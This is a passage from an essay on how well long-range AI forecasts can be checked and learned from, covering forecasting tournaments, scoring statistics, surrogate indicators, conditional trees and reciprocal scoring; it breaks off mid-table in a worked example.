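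It is unclear whether anyone has a theory of AI progress that good. Explicit models do seem to help. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) uses five case studies to argue that models are better than expert judgment and that experts are generally overconfident. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking a prediction into parts, stating its assumptions, and asking whether the model would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law, the trend of exponential improvement in computer chips, mainly needs a market economy and no major catastrophe.

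But data are most useful where AI already has some ability. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating from past performance is often reliable for tasks that AI can do at least minimally well, but works much worse for tasks it can't do yet. The article also predicts that most of AI's future economic benefits will come from tasks it can't do yet. For those tasks, forecasters have to rely more on theory, which they have had fewer chances to check.

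A mistaken assumption can also do more harm in a sophisticated model, as it did for the regression learner in the simulated factory. Sempere suspects that forecasters may not be considering the correct account of AI progress. He notes that observers, including researchers who had worked on AI risk for years, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He doesn't think forecasters should give up on probabilities, since the alternatives could be worse.

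### Predictions that researchers could test

The following predictions are inferences from experiments on other tasks:

- Forecasters who see only the computing power already running will underestimate its growth while construction is speeding up, and overestimate it after construction slows. Showing them the unfinished data centers will reduce both errors but not eliminate them.
- When a predicted date passes without the event, forecasters will usually choose a later date and keep the same reasoning. Researchers could check this by comparing written explanations from before and after.
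- Good scores on one-year questions will be only a weak guide to accuracy on ten-year questions about AI. When the best short-term forecasters are wrong about the longer period, they will more often have expected too little change than too much.
- Additional years of forecasting will increase people's confidence in their ten-year forecasts more than their accuracy.
- In a simulated technology with a hidden delay, people with an explicit model will do better than people without one, but their advantage will shrink as the delay assumed in the model gets further from the truth. A laboratory could test this in an afternoon.

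## How much feedback can an AI forecaster collect?

Suppose someone writes down 20 forecasts about AI at the end of every year. If all of them look one year ahead, 180 will have resolved by the end of the tenth year, meaning that the forecaster can check whether they came true. If all of them look five years ahead, 100 will have resolved. If all of them look ten years ahead, none will have.

| Years of forecasting | Resolved, one year ahead | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead | 25 years ahead |
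|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 380 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 40 | 780 | 700 | 600 | 300 |

Over a long career, a forecaster can collect almost as many results from ten-year forecasts as from one-year forecasts, but has far fewer chances to use one result to improve the next forecast. A distiller who ages whisky for ten years can fill new casks every year, but has to choose the recipe for the 2031 casks long before tasting the 2030 ones. In forty years, the distiller can try a recipe, taste the whisky and change the recipe only about four times.

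Over forty years, a forecaster can complete about 40 successive rounds of forecasting, checking and revising at a one-year horizon, 8 at five years, 4 at ten, and one at 25. The students who launched a simulated product had five rounds, each with 40 quarters of quick results, and most of them still couldn't beat a naive rule.

### Telling two forecasters apart

People also want to know which forecasters to trust. Suppose Clara is a better forecaster than David, with a long-run Brier score 0.02 lower. This would be the gap if Clara always gave the right probability and David was always 14 percentage points off, because 0.14² is about 0.02.

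On any one question, luck matters much more than this. David may say 80% and Clara 60%, and if the event happens, David gets the better score. Suppose the gap between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is ten times the difference we are looking for. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2/√*n*. By the usual standard, we want the gap to be at least two standard errors:

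0.02 = 2 × 0.2/√*n*, so √*n* = 20 and *n* = 400

At 20 questions a year, the last of the 400 results would arrive after 21 years for one-year forecasts, 25 years for five-year forecasts, and 30 years for ten-year forecasts. Even then, we would have only about an even chance of seeing a large enough gap, since the observed average is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. We would need about 800 questions for an 80% chance.

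Bigger differences show up much sooner. If David's score were worse by 0.10, 16 questions would be enough to detect the difference. A community can therefore spot its worst forecasters fairly quickly, but ranking the good ones may take a generation.

### Why questions about AI tend to move together

The calculation assumes that each question provides new evidence. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether it will rain tomorrow in ten neighboring villages. If one storm covers all ten, the forecaster gets ten results but learns little more than they would from one.

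If the gaps between their scores on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.1, 400 questions carry the information of 400/40.9, or about 10. Adding more hardly helps:

| Questions | Worth, if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.01 | If *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
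| 400 | 400 | 80 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

The last two columns approach a ceiling of 1/*r*. Clara and David need as much evidence as 400 independent questions would provide, so if the correlation is above 0.0025, no number of questions would be enough.

Answers to questions about AI tend to correlate because a few causes affect many of them. A better training method can raise a model's scores in mathematics, programming and reading at the same time, while a shortage of chips can slow progress in all three. If Clara expects fast progress and David expects slow progress, many of their questions will be versions of the same question, and whoever is right about the general pace will win most of them.

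The formula's result is too pessimistic if questions from different years are less correlated. Suppose that only questions from the same year correlate, again at 0.1. Each year's 20 questions then provide as much evidence as about seven independent ones, and Clara and David would need 58 years of questions. They could get more independent evidence by also forecasting rainfall and elections, but those results would show less about who understands AI.

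### What became of some 25-year forecasts

Researchers have scored very few forecasts made decades ahead. Some of the best come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

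The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" rule assigns every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule is a fairly demanding comparison.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
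| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists in nuclear weapons forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they had given a probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. They spent only about a minute on each country. These results suggest that Kahneman and Klein, who called long-range political forecasting impossible, were wrong about at least one kind.

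Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Errors about borders also grew roughly two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast.

The nuclear result rests on very few events, since only three countries changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The researchers asked about most countries in both years and at three horizons, so Pakistan accounts for five of the ten positive outcomes among the 126 they scored. They report that the specialists' advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001), but their test treats the 126 outcomes as independent. If the specialists were right about Pakistan for one good reason, they got credit for it five times.

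Their forecasts of nuclear war show how much a ranking can depend on one event. In 1997, the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear war broke out, so the specialists have the better score. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse combined score on the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.85 against 0.73. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, history ran only once, so nobody can tell whether the yearly risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller.

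Many forecasters also had trouble extending a risk over time. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays the same, it has a 36% chance in ten years and a 67% chance in 25. People who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or expected the risk to fall.

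The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and the period was fairly calm. They also think a few facts could explain most of the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a country had an active weapons program and felt its existence was under threat. AI changes much faster, and nobody has shown that a similarly short list of facts works for forecasting it.

### Why most old forecasts don't help

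Long-range forecasts are not rare. Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in past ones for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that relies on forecasts, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little from them.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 might count, or the forecast might require a machine that could also hold a conversation.

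Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the actual figure, but they gave different numbers, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most old forecasts also come without probabilities. Someone who was right half the time did badly if they were 90% sure of each forecast, but may have done very well if they were predicting unlikely events. Often nobody checked whether the forecasts came true, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, this was the case for even the most prominent long-range studies he had seen.

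Better-designed studies have mostly tested short-range forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, the large forecasting tournament that made Tetlock's "superforecasters" famous, most questions resolved within one to six months. Such questions give forecasters plenty of feedback, but only about near-term events.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the others superforecasters, meaning people with a record of unusual accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

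| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

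Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. This is some evidence that the experts understood AI better, but its strength depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the evidence from each would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But language models improved faster than expected in general, and that could explain all four results. In that case the evidence is closer to what a single question provides, between two and four to one.

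The results on climate technology are also a reason for caution. Experts in that subject expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

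Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend.

The tournament's organizers hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. So far they can't, because the correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-term and long-term forecasting skill might be unrelated, or 38 questions might be too few to measure anyone's skill well.

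Four months of discussion didn't settle the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much.

### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, expecting to be wrong in places, and wrote predictions that others could check. In February 2026, it graded its predictions about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures went at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

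The 65% combines very different results. In the scenario, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. The graders averaged within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. If they had counted every prediction equally, they would have got 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. This is the same problem Clara and David had, because seven predictions about computing power provide more evidence than one prediction but less than seven independent ones.

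One result depends on which version of the forecast people score. METR's measure of the programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as in the project's own model of a scenario like *AI 2027*, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks almost exactly right if judged by the model, but much too fast if judged by the graph.

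The benchmark used to score a forecast can also be faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder ("OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on"). Flawed tests may therefore explain part of the shortfall on that prediction.

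A pace of 65% doesn't mean that the scenario was badly wrong. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A median date should turn out too early about half the time. It would take many scenarios to find out whether Kokotajlo's medians are too early in general.

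Other forecasters made mistakes in both directions about the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey in which people predicted AI's progress over 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The AI Futures Project notes that they also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Someone learning from these results might conclude that forecasters should expect either less or more of AI, depending on which question they looked at.

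### Which forecasts have resolved?

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, may have the longest published record of regular AI forecasts. It has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, but we can't tell whether that is good without knowing how hard the forecasts were. Even if all 69 were independent, luck alone could have moved the rate by 12 points either way.

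Some grades given to forecasts aren't final. In *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), a forum writer graded eight major predictions from an essay that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. Three were "on track" but could still fail, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade.

| Record | Resolved | Time from forecast to result | Still open |
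|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 38 questions, only some about AI | up to about 3 years | 134 questions |
| *AI 2027* | 15 quantitative predictions about 2025, some graded from rough estimates | less than a year | everything about 2026 and 2027 |
| State of AI Report | 69 forecasts | about a year | 9 forecasts for 2027 |
| *Situational Awareness* | 1 clear miss | 2 years | 7 predictions, including those "on track" |

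These records contain 123 results in total. Some have nothing to do with AI, and none took much more than three years to arrive. Even the 152 resolved AI questions on Metaculus are far fewer than 400, and many of the people in these records answered different questions.

### How the long-range forecasts have moved

Forecasters have revised their long-range dates much more often than they have seen a result. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as that person.

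The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Because these dates depend on that assumption, someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%.

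The institute had also asked panelists in the summer of 2025 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered then and again later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

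One of the panel's short-term forecasts almost came true while people were still answering. When the survey began, the best AI model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. This is some evidence that the experts underestimated progress, but it is one result on one measure.

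Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focuses on the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

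Their reasons were that new models had done well, METR had improved its method, and they now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to handle to reach the milestone, from three years of a person's work to one, because a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

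If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, AI would take a little over six months to get from one-year tasks to three-year tasks. So roughly a third of Kokotajlo's revision came from that last change, his new view of what the milestone needs. He may well be right about it, but nothing has happened yet that could show this. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat more confidence in them, because of better models and evidence.

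The forecasts on Metaculus may instead have moved later. In July 2026, its list of questions on AGI showed a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a little over six years away, whereas Ord had put the site's forecast at about five years. The comparison is rough, since Ord's figure is rounded and may come from a different question.

### Slow learning, sensible updating or different questions?

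If forecasters were learning slowly, we would expect them to repeat the same mistake and correct only part of it each time. The long decline in people's AGI timelines looks a bit like this. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years.

A person who reasons well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise a probability. If Clara says there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, and she expects to say 40% next year, she should say 40% now. So if someone's probabilities rise year after year, they may have been giving too little weight to the evidence. But every group of forecasters saw the same surprises, such as the sudden success of language models, so five groups that revise after the same event provide little more evidence of slow learning than one.

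Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions fit slow learning less well, because their forecast dates moved later and then earlier. Sensible people revise in roughly this way when the news is mixed, but so do people who overreact to the latest model, and we can't distinguish the two from the dates alone.

Forecast dates can also move later without any bad news. Suppose buses arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average. However long a passenger has waited, they should expect to wait ten more minutes. At noon they expect the bus at 12:10, and at 12:05, if it hasn't come, they expect it at 12:15. The passenger hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, if the median date on Metaculus moved one year later over two years, its forecasters would still think AGI was a year closer than before.

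The superforecasters may be an example of real learning. They were further off than the experts about AI in the 2022 tournament, and since the summer of 2025 they have raised their estimate of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts have. But the panel and the tournament asked different questions and may have included different people. The superforecasters also started with a lower estimate, so they had more room to move toward everyone else.

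Different definitions explain some of the disagreement between groups. In July 2026, Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, four years before its date for the "first general AI system". Kokotajlo's 2028 and the expert panel's 2050 also contradict each other less than they seem to, because a company might be willing to lay off its programmers long before AI could outperform the best lawyers, accountants and architects at a reasonable cost. But definitions can't explain why people change their answers to the same question, unless they have started to read it differently.

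Testing whether forecasters learn requires following the same people through several rounds of similar questions, with results in between, to see whether their accuracy improves. A revised date for AGI doesn't show whether a forecaster has become more accurate. The 2022 tournament comes closest to such a test. Its next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts in the subject 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on the 2030 questions with their accuracy on the earlier ones. If the participants then make new eight-year forecasts, the results of that second round will arrive in 2038.

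## What can stand in for outcomes that arrive too late?

Forecasters who don't want to wait until 2038 for an outcome can use several substitutes that they can check sooner. Each substitute tests only part of a long-range judgment, and a forecaster who does well on that part may mistake it for proof of the rest.

### What an early sign checks

An *intermediate indicator* is an event or measure that resolves early and seems to bear on a later outcome. Suppose Emma is forecasting whether some event will happen by 2035, and has an indicator that will resolve by the end of 2027. She writes down three probabilities:

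- The indicator has a 50% chance of happening.
- If it happens, the event has a 60% chance.
- If it doesn't happen, the event has a 20% chance.

Her forecast for the event is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 40%.

At the end of 2027, this forecast will rise to 60% or fall to 20%. The result can be used to score only her first number. It provides no evidence about whether 60% and 20% were right, even though the change may feel like learning a lot about the event.

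Suppose Frank also gives the indicator a 50% chance but expects it to alarm regulators. He puts the event at 30% if the indicator happens and 50% if it doesn't, so his overall forecast is also 40%. If the indicator happens, he and Emma get the same Brier score for it, and then her forecast rises to 60% while his falls to 30%. After that, only the outcome in 2035 can favor one of them over the other, and if the event happens, it will favor Emma by just two to one. Their forecasts for the case where the indicator doesn't happen will never be scored.

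An early sign is therefore only as useful as the forecaster's knowledge of how it relates to the later outcome. Economists have worked out what a forecaster would need to know about that relationship.

### When an early measure can replace a late one

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of a late result. Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Older records show that each extra point in math goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 point higher. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points, which researchers can calculate before the children are old enough to graduate.

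This works under three conditions:

- *Unconfoundedness:* among similar children in the experiment, which ones get a small class has nothing to do with how they would have done anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy:* once we know a child's test scores and background, knowing the size of the class tells us nothing more about graduation. This fails if small classes also teach self-discipline, which the tests miss.
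- *Comparability:* test scores go with graduation in the same way in the older records as in the experiment.

If *Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early results, *X* the child's background and *W* the class size, the last two conditions are:

surrogacy: P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*)

comparability: P(*Y* | *S*, *X*) is the same in both sets of data

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program that ran in four parts of California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from people's work, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters. They used data from the other three places to link early results to late ones. The predicted effect on employment over nine years was close to the effect measured directly, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

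Companies have had similar success over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with the results after 63 days. The predictions and the results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions missed between 21% and 35% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching.

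The method should also predict the late outcome instead of treating early success as the goal. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after one month, a surrogate index matched the effect later measured on 18-month revenue. A policy chosen to maximize early revenue did no detectably better than making no change.

All of these researchers had long-term results from a comparable case. Riverside's long-term results could be predicted after eighteen months only because someone had already waited nine years for results in Los Angeles. No country has twenty years of results from human-level AI, so Emma's 60% and 20% have to come from theory or from looser comparisons.

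Even a well-measured link between an early signal and a later outcome can break when the system changes. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative ads that clicks go with purchases, and then switches to clickbait. Clicks rise, but nobody wants the product. Similarly, if AI developers train their models for a particular test, the score might rise without the models becoming more useful at work.

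Sometimes the early measure even moves in the opposite direction from the later outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change makes customers more active now but leads more of them to leave later. One cause is a hidden factor that affects both the early and the late result, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to correct.

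Using several early measures reduces these risks. Clickbait attracts clicks but doesn't keep people on a shop's website, so an advertiser who tracks both is harder to fool. A forecaster could ask whether a model does well on unfamiliar tasks and whether companies keep paying for it. But Athey and colleagues prove that when the early and late results come from separate groups of people, as in the class-size example, no one can tell from the data whether the three conditions hold. Someone has to argue that they do from knowledge of the system, or wait for the late results.

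### Choosing indicators with conditional trees

Emma could follow hundreds of indicators, and most would barely change her mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find the indicators that are useful for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

In interviews of about an hour each, 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. Most built a path of increasingly serious signs, such as one by 2030, another by 2050 and a third by 2070. These signs form a *conditional tree*, in which each branch shows the risk if the events along it happen.

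The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the risk if it did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by how much information each one could be expected to provide:

information = P(yes) × *D*(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × *D*(risk if no, risk now)

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

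*D* measures how far a probability has moved, from *p* to *q*, and is 0 if it hasn't moved. The researchers divided the result by its largest possible value, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is what a person would gain from learning the final answer.

Here is the calculation for Emma's indicator and two others she might have chosen. Her forecast today is 40% in every row:

| Indicator | Chance it happens | Event if it happens | Event if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty it resolves |
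|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma's | 50% | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 2% | 95% | 39% | 2% |
| Barely relevant | 50% | 42% | 38% | 0.1% |

The dramatic indicator would nearly settle the matter if it happened, but she should expect to learn little from watching for it.

The most informative question in the study was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would, on average, remove 6.34% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The most informative of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites would remove 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025).

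This comparison favors the interviews somewhat, because people on forecasting sites don't usually write questions to learn about extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, who spent no more than a minute on each question. Even the best question would reduce the uncertainty by only about 6%.

More importantly, the ranking measures how much people expect to change their minds, not how much they should. Emma's indicator resolves 13% of her uncertainty and 3% of Frank's, so both have some reason to watch it, but one of them will draw the wrong conclusion from it. If forecasters misunderstand how AI could cause a disaster, they will choose indicators that fit that mistaken view.

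A tree makes such disagreements visible. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their views. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical ones put it at 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would have to see evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong.

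The public can record similar judgments on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series with four indicators and a question about 2100. For each indicator, people answer the 2100 question twice, once assuming the indicator happens and once assuming it doesn't. McCaslin and her colleagues propose checking, when the 2030 indicator questions resolve, whether people change their minds as they said they would. This would test people's consistency, but researchers would still have to wait until 2100 to learn whether the new beliefs were right.

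### Predicting what other forecasters will say

A forecaster can also get a score without any event happening. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the median of the other group. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully and report what they find, the best strategy is to do the same.

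They tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the same month, including temperatures, oil prices and coronavirus cases. Some competed for prizes for accuracy. Others competed to come closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group had a prize draw that had nothing to do with their forecasts. On the main measure of error, lower is better and the control group's average is 0:

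| Prize for | Median error | Median time on the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Nothing (control) | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

Predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as predicting actual outcomes. It worked slightly worse on a second measure that also accounted for how uncertain people were (*p* = 0.03).

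However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted the answers of a separate expert panel instead of a group like their own. The questions also resolved within a month and were on topics where superforecasters usually guess well. The experiment shows that such a prize makes people try harder, which is useful for a question about 2045, but not that the group they are trying to match will be right.

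A second study by Karger and colleagues shows the problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year.

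The teams didn't talk to each other, but they could read the same news stories and epidemiological models. Two groups can agree because both are right or because both relied on the same mistaken source, and they score equally well either way.

People forecasting AI have also made errors in common. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result in mathematics. Someone paid to match their forecast would have done best by also answering 2.3%, and would have had a perfect score until the day of the result.

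Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. An employee who has seen an unpublished breakthrough should leave it out of the forecast if the other group hasn't heard of it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if a company keeps its result secret, those chances aren't independent, and a larger team of outsiders won't help much.

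The 2022 tournament measured skill at predicting other people's forecasts as a stand-in for long-range accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the best fifth on this skill put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

Perhaps people who understand both sides of the argument conclude that the risk is low. But the measure may also partly reflect how typical a person's views are, because someone with a typical view can predict other people well just by assuming that they agree, while someone with an unusual view has to work out what others think.

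Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the information from such methods may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but they think it would still be worth having.

### Writing the model down

An explicit causal model specifies what leads to what, how long each step takes and what is already in progress. Suppose a forecaster expects 9 gigawatts of unfinished data centers to open by the end of 2027, but only 6 do. The forecast for 2028 depends on what happened to the other 3. If they are still under construction, the forecaster assumed too short a delay and should expect them to open in 2028. If the companies have canceled them, the forecaster trusted the plans too much and should not expect them to open.

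A model can also help reveal when a forecast was right by luck. Suppose 9 gigawatts do open, but 3 of the gigawatts the forecaster was counting on were canceled, and 3 others came from small sites the forecaster didn't know about. Anyone who compares the model with what opened will see that the total was right only because two mistakes offset each other.

The training experiments give this approach some support, since causal maps and practice helped people more than results alone. But the experimenters had built the simulated systems, so they could show people the correct structure. Nobody can give AI forecasters a correct map of AI progress. Writing down a model lets them find a wrong number in it, but not a cause they have left out.

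Other people might notice the missing cause. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and filling in your own probabilities, on the grounds that people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to create one. If Frank did this with Emma's three numbers, the two would discover within minutes that they disagree about what the indicator means.

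Forecasters could also practice on simulated technologies, or on historical cases whose outcomes they don't know, though the skill might not carry over to AI.

### A forecasting record for one question

Suppose Emma's event is a collapse in the number of programming jobs. At the end of 2026, she might write the following record, in which the numbers are only for illustration:

| Element | Emma's entry | Evidence for including it |
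|---|---|---|
| Horizon | By the end of 2035, official statistics count fewer than half as many US software developers as in 2025 | Strong: researchers could not score many old forecasts because they were too vague |
| Condition | No law or agreement stops the sale of AI programming systems for more than a year in total | Logic only |
| Assumed delays | Two to six years from a capable system until most companies rely on it, then one or two until jobs fall | Inference from simulated learners, which did badly when they assumed the wrong delay |
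| Pending commitments | 12 gigawatts of data centers under construction, with 9 due to open by the end of 2027 | Inference from the beer game, where players neglected what they had on order |
| First indicator | By the end of 2027, an AI system completes 40 of 50 unpublished software projects, each a month's work for a skilled programmer | Eight people tested the method of ranking indicators, but nobody has tested this one |
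| Second indicator | By the end of 2031, most large software companies let AI release code without human review | The same |
| Revision rule | The probabilities in the next table | Correct as arithmetic, but untested as a habit |

The projects in the first indicator are unpublished so that developers can't train a system on them. If a system passes at the end of 2027, the delays imply that jobs should fall between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. Even if a system passes, Emma gives the event only a 60% chance, because companies might want far more software if it becomes cheaper.

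She then fixes her revisions in advance:

| First indicator | Second indicator | Chance of this combination | Forecast for 2035 |
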